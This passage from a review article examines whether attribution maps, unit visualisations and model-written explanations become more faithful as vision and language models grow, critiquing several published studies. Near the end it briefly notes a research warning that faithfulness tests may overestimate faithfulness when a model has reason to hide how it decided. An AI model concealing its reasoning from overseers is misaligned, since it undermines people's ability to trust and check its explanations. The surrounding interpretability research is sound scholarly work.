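| Pneumothorax | 0.014 | 0.009–0.033 |

Integrated Gradients, for instance, scored between 0.201 and 0.235 on the COVID-19 images and between 0.328 and 0.358 on the cat and dog images. But photographers tend to put pets in the middle, so a map that always favoured the centre might score as high on the pet images. Cedro and Chlebus don't report that baseline.

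DPP varied even less for the gradient, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP, with averages between 0.495 and 0.504 on every network and dataset. Maps with mixed signs on the object get the same score as noise, so these averages don't prove that the maps were noise. Cedro and Chlebus acknowledge that the measure discriminates poorly for these methods.

When the maps of both a small and a large network score about as well as random numbers, the comparison can't show whether one map describes its network better. The informative comparisons are those where at least some of the scores are well above chance. These are the clearest, in RRA:

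| Networks and method | Dataset | Chance | Scores, from fewest to most layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNets, Grad-CAM | COVID-19 | 0.181 | 0.221, 0.285, 0.323 |
| DenseNets, feature permutation | COVID-19 | 0.181 | 0.336, 0.377, 0.344 |
| ResNets, feature permutation | COVID-19 | 0.181 | 0.345, 0.347, 0.279, 0.301 |
| DenseNets, Grad-CAM | Cats and dogs | 0.297 | 0.383, 0.406, 0.368 |
| ResNets, Grad-CAM | Cats and dogs | 0.297 | 0.368, 0.360, 0.373, 0.411 |

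Grad-CAM improved steadily with depth for DenseNets on the COVID-19 images, but not for DenseNets on cats and dogs. For ResNets, feature permutation did worse in the two deeper networks. These results support the claim in the study's title that scaling doesn't consistently improve localisation. They don't show that size has no effect, since the effect may differ between methods and datasets, and in many comparisons the measure couldn't have detected one.

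The Grad-CAM comparison of the two transformers probably gives no evidence about the effect of scale. In the standard design, the classifier reads only the class token, an extra token that patches influence only through attention. Cedro and Chlebus applied Grad-CAM to a normalisation layer that comes after the last attention step. If their networks follow this design, changing a patch's values at that layer can't change the class score, so the map can't show which patches mattered. The results fit this explanation. The transformers' Grad-CAM maps scored 0.195 and 0.203 on the COVID-19 images and 0.313 and 0.315 on the pet images, all close to chance. Shuffling the input pixels also changed the maps by an amount that rounds to zero, although maps with very small values would give the same result.

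### Accurate networks with almost no overlap

On the pneumothorax images, most networks classified fairly well, but their maps hardly overlapped the masks. The best network reached an AUC of 0.87, meaning that it scored a random X-ray with the condition higher than a random one without it 87% of the time. No combination of network and method had an average RRA above 0.033. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may rely on something outside the marked regions, but they also note that the masks are tiny.

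The small size of the masks could alone explain the result for the coarse methods. The average mask covers 709 pixels, which is less than three of the 256-pixel patches that feature permutation uses and about 0.7 of a cell on the 7-by-7 grid that Grad-CAM gets from the last layer of a ResNet. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues consider four cells necessary for a peak to land in the target reliably.

Resolution doesn't explain the low scores of the gradient-based methods, because they assign a value to every pixel. The highest of these scores, 0.033, is more than twice the chance level of 0.014, which is better relative to chance than any score on the cats and dogs. But a map can beat chance here just by locating the lungs. If the lungs fill a third of the image, picking pixels at random within them would score about 0.04, more than any network in the study.

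So the low overlap could come from the network, the map or the mask, and these scores can't distinguish between them. Researchers could test the network directly by replacing the marked region with matching tissue from a healthy X-ray and checking whether the prediction changes. If the prediction changed, the network would be using the region and the maps would be missing it. If the prediction stayed the same, the network might be relying on a chest tube or some other sign of treatment, and a map that avoided the mask could be correct.

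On this dataset, the ResNet-50 trained from scratch reached an AUC of only 0.77, with a standard deviation of 0.07 across seeds, while the other ResNets reached 0.86. This also complicates the comparison between sizes, because the ResNet-50's maps may differ due to its poor performance rather than its size.

### Pretraining and randomised weights

Pretraining had no consistent effect on localisation either. Of 60 comparisons between a pretrained network and the same architecture trained from scratch, 30 showed a significant difference, and the pretrained network did better in 15 of those. But 14 of the 30 involve a DenseNet-121 pretrained on chest X-rays, which failed to converge on the COVID-19 and pet images. The pretrained network did better in 8 of the remaining 16.

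Within that even split, the results differed by dataset. On cats and dogs, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet did better in all four significant comparisons, with a Grad-CAM score of 0.458 against 0.373 without pretraining, possibly because ImageNet contains many photographs of dogs and cats. On the pneumothorax images, a DenseNet-121 pretrained on 224,316 chest X-rays did worse than one trained from scratch in all four significant comparisons. Both had an AUC of 0.86, but the RRA of their gradient maps was 0.014 with pretraining and 0.033 without. Pretraining on similar images therefore didn't reliably move the maps towards the marked regions.

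Cedro and Chlebus also tested whether the maps depend on what the networks had learned. They replaced the weights of ten randomly chosen layers with random values and computed one minus the absolute correlation between the maps before and after. A value of 0 means the map kept its pattern, and a value near 1 means it changed almost completely. They used 32 pet photographs per seed for this test.

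| Network | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | Feature permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| ViT-L/16 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50, from scratch | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
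| ResNet-50, pretrained | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Maps of the deeper convolutional networks mostly changed more than those of the shallower ones, while maps of the larger transformer changed slightly less than those of the smaller one. Pretraining had a larger effect than size, and Cedro and Chlebus conclude that it makes the maps depend more strongly on learned weights.

That reading is plausible, but randomisation tests favour noisy maps. If deeper networks have noisier gradients, their maps would change more without being more faithful. Randomising ten layers also affects more than half of ResNet-18 but only about a tenth of ResNet-101. The table does show that all of these methods depend on the weights.

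### The trend depends on the explanation method

Results from vision-language models, which learn to match images with text, suggest another reason for caution. *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) compared seven methods on three sizes of OpenCLIP, an openly available family of such models. Each method produced a heatmap for the name of an object in the photograph. The team kept the area where the heatmap was above the midpoint of its range and compared it with points that people had marked as on or off the object. The scores below are intersection over union on those points, in percent.

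| Method | ViT-B/16 (smallest) | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 (largest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeGrad | 48.4 | 47.7 | 46.5 |
| TextSpan | 9.4 | 21.7 | 23.7 |
| Attention rollout | 8.8 | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 8.7 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| CheferCAM | 5.9 | 2.5 | 9.5 |

The Grad-CAM results alone would suggest that larger models rely on the wrong parts of the photographs, the opposite of what the TextSpan results would suggest. The models, photographs and marked points are the same in every row, so the direction of the trend must depend at least partly on the explanation method.

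The fixed threshold probably matters as well. On ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, LeGrad had a higher intersection over union than TextSpan, 58.7% against 40.3%. But they scored nearly the same on average precision, which uses the whole range of thresholds, at 82.5% and 81.4%. When a map has a few extreme peaks, only a tiny area is above the halfway point, even if the map ranks the pixels well. If those peaks become more extreme in larger models, intersection over union will fall even if the ranking stays the same.

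### Deleting one patch at a time

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, avoid masks altogether. They designed their test, the in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS), specifically to compare different networks. It works as follows:

1. Divide every image into 16 patches of equal size.
2. Fine-tune the network for 30 epochs on ImageNet, with one random patch blanked out in half of the training images.
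3. For each test image, blank out each patch in turn and record how far the score of the correct class falls.
4. Add up the attribution within each patch.
5. Compute the rank correlation between the 16 sums and the 16 falls, and average it over the 50,000 test images.

Let $x_n^{(m)}$ be image $n$ without patch $m$, $f$ the score of the correct class before conversion to a probability, and $A_{n,m}$ the total attribution in the patch. With $r$ for the rank correlation,

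$$\text{IDSDS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r\Big(\big(A_{n,m}\big)_{m=1}^{16},\ \big(f(x_n) - f(x_n^{(m)})\big)_{m=1}^{16}\Big)$$

Fine-tuning ensures that images with one blank patch are no longer outside the network's training distribution. The patch is chosen at random, so its position carries no information about the class. This avoids the leak that makes remove-and-retrain tests unreliable.

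The rank correlation makes scores from different networks more comparable. Suppose an image has four patches, removing them lowers the class score by 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and 0.1, and their attributions are 5, 1, 2 and 3. The ranks are (4, 2, 3, 1) and (4, 1, 2, 3), which gives a correlation of 0.4. If another network behaved the same way but had class scores three times as large, the falls would be 6.0, 1.5, 3.0 and 0.3. Their order is the same, so the correlation would still be 0.4, but the average fall used in AOPC would triple. If the falls aren't tied, the correct order also scores 1 and a random order averages 0, whether the network relies on one patch or many.

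The fine-tuned network seems close to the one people use, though not identical. The probability of the correct class differed by 0.049 on average between the original and the fine-tuned ResNet-50, compared with 0.133 between a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. Accuracy on intact images hardly changed for most networks.

On ResNet-50, most scores were low. Integrated Gradients averaged over random baselines scored highest among the methods that work on any standard network, at 0.255. Grad-CAM scored 0.236, ordinary Integrated Gradients 0.196 and the gradient 0.127. The fine-tuning affected the ranking, since Grad-CAM led by 0.342 to 0.261 in the same test on the original network. With 64 patches instead of 16, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, so a score is meaningful only for a given grid.

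### Scores fall with depth and width

Hesse and colleagues then compared ResNets with 18, 50, 101 and 152 layers. Most attribution methods scored lower as depth increased, and the same happened with VGG networks, an older convolutional design. Most methods also scored lower on Wide ResNet-50 than on ResNet-50, which has the same number of layers but fewer channels in them. The paper shows these trends in charts without giving the values, so it is hard to say how steep they are.

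Scores also varied with the type of network. Attributions scored best on VGG-16, worse on ResNet-50 and worst on ViT-B/16. VGG-16 has about 138 million parameters, more than either of the others, so parameter count alone doesn't predict the score. Smaller design choices had consistent effects too. Scores were higher on a ResNet-50 without batch normalisation, and for almost all methods they rose again without the constant bias terms that layers add to their outputs. Accuracy fell from 76.9% to 75.1% with the first change and to 73.3% with the second.

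Hesse and colleagues compared networks using the best attribution method for each, and found that more accurate networks tended to score lower on explanation quality. They describe this as the first large-scale empirical confirmation of a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. For the same gain in accuracy, adding depth lowered explanation quality more than adding width did. But the comparison mixes several architectures and includes only about a dozen networks, so it doesn't show that accuracy itself makes a network harder to explain.

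This is better evidence about faithfulness and scale than any localisation score, since it tests what the network responds to. It also meets several of the conditions for a sound comparison, because the ResNets share an architecture and training data, are tested with the same patches, and have all learned to handle the blank patch. However, each depth has only one pretrained network. Five fine-tuning runs of ResNet-50 gave almost identical scores, but they all started from the same weights, so they are weak evidence of how much two separately trained networks would differ.

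A more basic objection is that the score may fall even when attributions remain accurate. It measures agreement with the effect of removing each patch alone, so occlusion with the same patches would score 1 on any network. In the OR model from the previous section, the Shapley values are correct, but each feature has a substitute, so removing one at a time causes no drop in output for the values to correlate with. In a real network with such substitutes, the drops would be small and partly accidental, and a good attribution could score close to zero. If deeper networks have more substitutes, their scores will be lower even if their attributions are just as accurate.

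Figures in the paper hint that this could be happening. The team also measured accuracy after removing the most damaging patch from each image:

| Fine-tuned network | Accuracy, intact | Worst patch removed | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 70.6% | 43.4% | 27.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.9% | 54.0% | 23.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.9% | 55.9% | 22.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.8% | 57.5% | 21.3 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 78.5% | 57.7% | 20.8 |
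| BagNet-33 | 68.4% | 55.2% | 13.2 |

The deeper and wider ResNets depend less on any one patch, as we would expect if they had backup evidence. But robustness to a missing patch doesn't by itself lead to a low IDSDS. BagNet-33 loses the least accuracy when a patch is removed, yet it has by far the highest IDSDS, 0.797. It computes its class score by adding up evidence from small areas of the image, so each patch has its own effect on the score even when the predicted label stays the same. Removing pairs of patches as well as single ones would show whether the deeper ResNets have more backup evidence.

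### Agreement with what people find important

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared the attributions of 84 networks with people's judgements of which parts of an image matter. The human data came mainly from ClickMe, a game in which a player reveals parts of a photograph to help a neural network partner recognise the object. Pixels that players clicked more often count as more important.

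The team computed each network's gradient map and its rank correlation with the human map. They divided the result by 0.66, the correlation between the maps of two halves of the human players, so a score of 100% would mean that a network's map matches the human map as well as the two halves' maps match each other. DenseNet-121 scored highest, at 38%. ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, was the most accurate of the 84 networks, with 85.8% on ImageNet, and scored 22%. BagNet-33 also scored 22%, with an accuracy of only 63%.

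Fel and colleagues conclude that as networks have become more accurate than DenseNet-121, they have become less like people in what they use to recognise objects. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats this conclusion. The conclusion is about accuracy, not size, and the 84 networks also differ in architecture, training data and training method. Agreement between networks and people was low throughout. The average of all the human maps, which mostly marks the centre of the image, agreed with individual human maps better than half of the networks did.

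The correlation measures plausibility. A low value could mean that ConvNeXt uses different parts of the image from people, or that a raw gradient describes ConvNeXt less well than it describes DenseNet-121. The team found a similar trade-off in an experiment that tested recognition directly, which supports the first explanation. In that experiment, 199 people had to decide quickly whether a picture contained an animal, with between 1% and 100% of the important pixels visible. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since networks that the team trained to match the human maps became both more accurate and more similar to people.

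### Can people understand the parts of a larger network?

Post-hoc explanations can also describe internal parts of a network. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) studied single units, such as one channel of a convolutional layer. A common way to explain a unit is to show images that activate it strongly. They tested whether such images help people predict what else the unit responds to.

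Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images activated it more. Random guessing would be right half the time. The study covered 767 units in nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million, and collected over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 people.

With natural photographs as the explanation, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old, and most differences between networks weren't significant. Training a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B on 400 million images instead of about a million didn't make them easier to understand overall. In the versions trained on more data, people understood units in later layers better than units in earlier ones, so the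 extra data may have shifted the understandable units to later layers without adding more of them.

The 80% accuracy also overstates how well people understood the units, because the new images were the most and least activating ones in the dataset. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose slightly less extreme images for two of the networks, accuracy fell sharply, and it fell almost to chance when the explanations were synthetic images.

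This study tests whether people can generalise from example images that do activate the unit, so it doesn't measure faithfulness. It also covers a limited range of model sizes. A vision transformer with 22 billion parameters already existed, but its weights weren't public.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in the two-choice task. They repeated it for two of the networks but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's activation range, which reveal almost nothing about what the unit detects. People should then have been right about 50% of the time, by guessing. They were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, presumably because they could still rule out the image that resembled the weakly activating examples.

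The original scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines and find that the order reverses, with ViT-B/32 about 27 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 23 points above. But ResNet-50 also had less room to improve. It covers 23 of the 40 points between its baseline and a perfect score, while ViT-B/32 covers about 26 of 46, which is roughly 57% for both. By that measure the two are tied. The flaw therefore makes small differences between networks untrustworthy, but it doesn't show which network is easier to understand.

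The researchers' own experiment replaces single units, which often respond to several unrelated things, with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent the vision model's activations as combinations of a few patterns. People saw examples of a feature and clicked where they expected it to appear in a new image, instead of doing the two-choice task. A score of 50 is chance. They also described features in words, and the researchers measured how similar the descriptions were across people. The analysis includes about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

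| Vision transformer | Training | Clicking score | Similarity of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | images only | 71.0 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | images only | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | images with text | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | images with text | 71.4 | 0.443 |

The last four are foundation models, trained for general use on broad data. All four are the same size as ViT-B, but people understood their features less well, so something other than parameter count must explain the gap. One possible explanation is how spread out the features are, since networks with features concentrated in small areas scored higher (a rank correlation of 0.91 with the clicking score). The choice of test images may also have contributed, because using ImageNet photographs and the features most useful for ImageNet categories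 probably favours networks trained on labelled images.

Colin and colleagues describe interpretability as independent of capability because they found no significant correlation between interpretability and task performance. But with six networks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be significant. Their correlations with accuracy in classification and in segmentation (outlining objects) were all negative, between −0.48 and −0.77, so their data are compatible with a fairly strong trade-off. The only comparison between sizes is ViT-S against the larger ViT-B, and people did better with ViT-B on both measures in the table.

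## Do explanations of larger language models get better?

Attribution methods show no clear trend with size on language models either. The trend can reverse between two tests of the same models, or between two model families on the same test. Explanations that models write about themselves do tend to get more faithful with size, although a 2026 comparison found no clear trend among closed models, whose weights aren't public.

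With text, the features are tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes) or, if the input is long, whole sentences. Instead of ground-truth masks, some datasets have highlights, which are the words that people marked as the reason for the right answer. The biggest difference from images is the output. An image classifier gives one score to explain, but a chatbot generates its answer token by token, and each token depends on the ones before it. Researchers have to choose which part of the answer to explain, and two models will usually write different answers to the same question.

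### Four sizes of one classifier

The first direct study of model size was *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME* (Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues, 2024). The team tested four versions of DeBERTaV3 with 22 to 304 million parameters. DeBERTaV3 is a transformer that classifies text rather than generating it. In two of the datasets, MNLI and e-SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The third, CoS-e, has common-sense questions with five possible answers. The team explained 100 examples from each dataset with LIME and measured comprehensiveness, averaged over removing the top 10%, 30% and 50% of tokens. Where highlights existed, they also measured how much the explanations overlapped with them, using intersection over union.

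| Dataset and measure | Extra small | Small | Base | Large | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, comprehensiveness | 0.785 | 0.817 | 0.796 | 0.823 | 1.1 |
| e-SNLI, comprehensiveness | 0.726 | 0.724 | 0.764 | 0.778 | 1.6 |
| CoS-e, comprehensiveness | 0.304 | 0.316 | 0.356 | 0.391 | 3.1 |
| e-SNLI, overlap | 0.282 | 0.259 | 0.254 | 0.256 | −1.1 |
| CoS-e, overlap | 0.233 | 0.231 | 0.235 | 0.230 | −0.2 |

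The last column divides the change from the smallest to the largest model by its standard error. For comprehensiveness on CoS-e, the reported errors are 0.018 and 0.022, which gives

$$\frac{0.391 - 0.304}{\sqrt{0.018^2 + 0.022^2}} = \frac{0.087}{0.028} \approx 3.1$$

A ratio below about 2 could easily be chance, so only CoS-e shows a clear rise. (This calculation treats the two sets of scores as independent. If all four models explained the same texts, comparing them text by text would be more precise.)

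Even the rise on CoS-e may have little to do with the quality of LIME's explanations. Removing words can't lower a probability by more than its starting value, so a more confident model can get a higher score. Suppose the average confidence was 0.45 for the smallest model and 0.58 for the largest, and removing LIME's top words eliminated two-thirds of it in both. The scores would be 0.30 and 0.39, almost exactly as reported, even though the explanations were equally good. Heyen and colleagues did not normalise the scores by the range possible for each model, as normalised AOPC does, or compare them with the scores from removing random words.

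Heyen and colleagues draw a bolder conclusion from the overlap scores. Accuracy rose with model size but agreement with the human highlights didn't, and they take this as a sign that LIME's explanations are out of line with the models' internal processes. This assumes that a more accurate model relies more on the words people mark. But a model might predict "contradiction" because the second sentence contains "nobody", and a larger model might make better use of such cues. As with masks, a faithful explanation of such a model would score poorly. We would also expect flat overlap if LIME were equally faithful at every size and none of the models reasoned the way the annotators did.

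The data are also a weak test of the argument. On e-SNLI, accuracy rose only from 92.0% to 93.2%, too little to expect a visible change in overlap across 100 examples. On CoS-e, the models were right just 33% to 38% of the time. LIME explained the answer the model chose, while the highlights support the correct answer, so in most cases the two were reasons for different answers. The overlap measure also limits the possible score, because it always selects the average share of tokens that people marked, which is 19% of the text in e-SNLI. In a 20-token example where the annotator marked two tokens, it selects four, so the best possible overlap is 2/4.

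Heyen and colleagues also have doubts about comprehensiveness. If two sentences are unrelated, they usually stay unrelated after the most important words are removed, so the prediction remains "neutral" however good the explanation is. Neutral pairs did generally score lower than contradictory ones. The researchers add that highlighted words can't express a logical relation between two sentences, which limits what any attribution could show on this task.

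### From 8 to 70 billion parameters

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* tests Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, which are much larger models that generate text. Its five datasets cover film reviews, yes-or-no questions, "why" questions about stories, and biographies for the model to continue.

Its tests remove words at random, with probabilities set by the attribution. Each token enters the network as an embedding, a list of numbers. If a token has an attribution $s_i$ between 0 and 1, the program keeps its embedding with probability $s_i$ and otherwise sets it to zero. Let $H_{\text{keep}}$ be the distance between the model's next-token probabilities before and after this change. $H_{\text{remove}}$ is the same distance when the program keeps each token with probability $1 - s_i$ instead, and $H_0$ the distance when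 it sets every embedding to zero. Then

$$\text{soft sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\ H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0}, \qquad \text{soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0}$$

Higher scores are better for both, unlike with ordinary sufficiency. For a long answer, the program computes them at every fifth generated token and averages them.

A method can improve these scores by giving high attributions to everything, because it then keeps more of the text. On one set of film reviews, random attributions kept 80 words on average, compared with 21 for the gradient, and beat every established method on soft sufficiency. To prevent this, the paper raises all the attributions to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that their average equals a target $\pi$. With attributions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and a target of 0.4, $\alpha$ is about 1.6 and the new values are 0.84, 0.33 and 0.03. The order stays the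 same, and every method keeps the same expected number of words. The final score is the area under the curve of the score against $\pi$, from 0.05 to 0.95.

The averages over the five datasets for Llama include these:

| Attribution | Sufficiency, 8B | Sufficiency, 70B | Comprehensiveness, 8B | Comprehensiveness, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.427 | 0.510 | 0.779 | 0.377 |
| Gradient | 0.500 | 0.603 | 0.878 | 0.385 |
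| Integrated Gradients | 0.504 | 0.601 | 0.864 | 0.366 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.493 | 0.619 | 0.768 | 0.416 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.593 | 0.919 | 0.420 |

Attention here means the weights the last layer assigns to each earlier token. Grad-ELLM, the paper's own method, combines attention with gradients.

The two models respond differently to missing words, so the difference between their scores doesn't show whether explanations improved with size. The larger model's sufficiency scores were better, but its comprehensiveness scores were about half as good. The scores of random attributions changed in the same way, even though random attributions can't become more or less faithful.

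The margin over random attributions is more informative, but it also gives conflicting results. On sufficiency, all seven methods tested on the 70B model beat random at both sizes, by slightly more at 70B. On comprehensiveness, random beat three of the seven at 70B, including Integrated Gradients. The 8B model's average comprehensiveness is hard to interpret because its scores on the yes-or-no questions ran from about 1.6 to 2.4. Blanking part of a question evidently changed that model's output more than blanking all of it, so dividing by $H_0$ inflated the scores. Without the yes-or-no questions, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and two related methods beat random by 0.04 to 0.05 at 8B and by at most about 0.01 at 70B, while attention kept most of its advantage.

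This is a weak reason to distrust gradient-based attributions on large models, because the researchers tested only one model of each size and ran the larger one with its weights rounded to 4 bits so that it would fit on a single graphics processor. They emphasise that Grad-ELLM still comes first on comprehensiveness at 70B. That result deserves some caution, because they chose how many layers Grad-ELLM uses for each dataset and model by how well it scored on these same measures. They also note that methods beat random only when more than half of the words remain, and they don't know whether this is because the models need the context or because the attributions rank the top words wrongly.

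Setting embeddings to zero still produces inputs unlike any real text. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* avoids this by comparing each prompt token with all the tokens that could have stood in its place. For a prompt $p$ and a response $r$, the attribution of token $i$ is

$$A_i = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_v P(v \mid \text{rest of } p)\, P(r \mid p \text{ with } v \text{ at } i)}$$

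where $v$ runs over the model's whole vocabulary. The numerator is the probability of the response with the actual token, and the denominator is the average over replacements, weighted by how well each one fits the rest of the prompt.

The paper compares this method with five others on six models and four faithfulness tests, and the method usually ranks first or close to first. But the comparison can't reliably show how scale affects explanations. The models have between 137 million and 1.7 billion parameters and mostly come from different families, so the effect of size can't be separated from the effects of training data and design. The comparison also uses only seven prompts.

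### When the answer takes several steps

Models that write out their reasoning are also harder to explain, because parts of the prompt may affect the answer only through earlier steps. Suppose a prompt says that Ann has 3 apples, buys 2 more, and each apple is worth $4. The model writes "3 + 2 = 5" and then "5 × 4 = 20". When it writes the second line, it may take the 5 from the first line without using the apple counts in the prompt again. In that case, a method that measures only the prompt's direct effects on the last line will identify the price but miss the two apple counts.

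Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace the influence through the intermediate lines. Their method, CAGE, first uses an ordinary attribution method to explain each generated sentence in terms of everything before it, both the prompt and the model's own earlier sentences. It sets negative values to zero and scales the rest to add up to 1. Then it multiplies the weights along each path. If the last line draws 0.6 on the first line and 0.4 on the price, and the first line draws 0.5 on each of the two sentences about apples, those sentences get $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$ each and the price gets 0.4. If $A$ is the matrix of direct weights, the total influence over all paths is

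$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

The multiplication assumes that influence passes on proportionally, and setting negative values to zero discards evidence against an answer. Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as an abstraction, not a direct account of the model's computation.

CAGE was tested on two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 by deleting prompt sentences in order of attribution. It beat direct attribution in every comparison, on maths problems, long questions and a task that required repeating facts from the prompt. Direct attributions of a reasoning model can therefore be incomplete even if each step is explained well, and longer reasoning has more intermediate steps that they can miss.

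The same experiments let us compare sizes. These are deletion scores for CAGE on the maths problems, where lower is better:

| Underlying method | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.229 | 0.412 | 0.297 | 0.196 |
| Attention × Integrated Gradients | 0.239 | 0.409 | 0.302 | 0.218 |
| Replacing a sentence, change in probability of the answer | 0.213 | 0.221 | 0.184 | 0.154 |
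| Replacing a sentence, change in all token probabilities | 0.208 | 0.222 | 0.198 | 0.158 |
| Replacing words with plausible alternatives (ReAGent) | 0.204 | 0.218 | 0.186 | 0.149 |

All five methods did worse on the larger Llama and better on the larger Qwen. For Llama, most of the drop was in the two methods that use Integrated Gradients, and the other three hardly changed. That looks more like a failure of Integrated Gradients on one model than an effect of size. The scores also aren't normalised, and each model wrote its own solutions, so the methods explained different text for the larger and smaller models.

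Walker and Ewetz also added irrelevant sentences to each problem and measured how well the attributions covered the sentences needed to solve it. With Integrated Gradients, coverage fell from 0.635 to 0.151 between the two Llama models and rose from 0.414 to 0.580 between the two Qwen models. This measure is less trustworthy than deletion. It counts a needed sentence as covered if the sentence's share of the attribution is between 50% and 150% of an equal split among the needed sentences. In the paper's example, needed and irrelevant sentences alternate, so an attribution that gave every sentence the same share would give each needed sentence at least half of that equal split and get a perfect score.

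### Attributions that shift with size

A different approach is to ask whether the attributions of a larger model change in a sensible direction. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, studied prompts on which a model had made a mistake. They found the first wrong token in its answer and a better token that would have put the answer back on track. They then explained the difference between the two tokens' scores,

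$$\Delta = \text{score(wrong token)} - \text{score(better token)}$$

using a version of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to transformers. A negative attribution means that part of the prompt favours the better token.

In one example, the prompt is to write a travel itinerary in the style of Shakespeare, without commas. Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters writes a comma after the first few words. The word "commas" in the instruction has no negative attribution for this model, but a clearly negative one for the model with 4 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues repeated this analysis for about 55 mistakes the smallest model made on IFEval, a test of following instructions. On average, the attribution of the instruction wasn't negative at 0.6 billion parameters but was clearly negative at 1.7 and 4 billion. They regard this as evidence that scaling brings "genuine improvements", rather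 than that the larger models exploit spurious cues.

But much of the shift follows from how the attributions are calculated. Relevance propagation divides $\Delta$ among the tokens, though this version preserves the total only approximately. When a larger model corrects the mistake, $\Delta$ becomes negative, so the attributions have to become more negative somewhere. In the corrected cases, they were negative for all three parts of the text: the instruction, the rest of the request and the answer so far. In the uncorrected cases, they were nearly the same at every model size. We would expect both results if the attributions were simply following the output.

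The choice of examples also contributes to the shift. The smallest model strongly favoured the wrong token in every example, so almost any other model would do better on average, including a second model of the same size. Reversing the comparison, using mistakes made by the 4-billion-parameter model, would show how much of the shift is due to this selection.

A shift in attribution isn't evidence of faithfulness, because an unfaithful method could also produce it. Evidence would have to come from changing the input. If the larger model really relies more on the instruction, deleting the instruction should change its $\Delta$ more than it changes the smaller model's. Tan and colleagues ran one check of this kind and report that masking about two of the top-ranked tokens was enough on average to turn the model away from the wrong token. This supports the claim that the attributions find tokens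 that matter, but it doesn't establish that the larger model improved for the reason the attributions suggest.

The heatmaps also did not explain some mistakes, especially in mathematics. For example, the smallest model had to continue $(1.0175)^{20} \approx 1.4$ and wrote 0 as the next digit instead of 1. No word in the prompt accounts for that error, and the researchers suggest that explaining it may require tracing the calculation inside the network.

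### Explanations that models write themselves

Language models can also explain their answers in words. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) tests these explanations by inserting a random adjective or adverb into a question. If the word changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. In one example, describing a building as "greyish" changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer about whether a man was outdoors, but its explanation didn't mention the word. A model could pass this test by always repeating the whole question, so the researchers also counted mentions of words that didn't change the answer. Their main score combines the mention rates for both kinds of word, over prompts asking for shorter and longer explanations. A model scores 0.5 if its mentions are unrelated to whether the word changed its answer. The researchers tested 75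 models. Published sizes ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and larger models scored higher within each family.

That is the clearest scaling trend in this area, but it was measured on common-sense questions. If a large model is swayed mostly by words that ought to matter, it can score well by giving a sensible explanation, without any insight into its own workings. Siegel and colleagues make a similar point and warn that results on such tasks could overestimate faithfulness where a model has a reason to hide how it decided. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) also finds a steep trend, with each doubling in size associated with about 12 percentage points more faithfulness, though gains that large can't continue for long because the scale ends at 100%.

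Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, included closed models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and there the trend disappears. They asked whether an explanation helps another language model predict what the first one will answer in a similar case, such as a patient who differs in one or two respects. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

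$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

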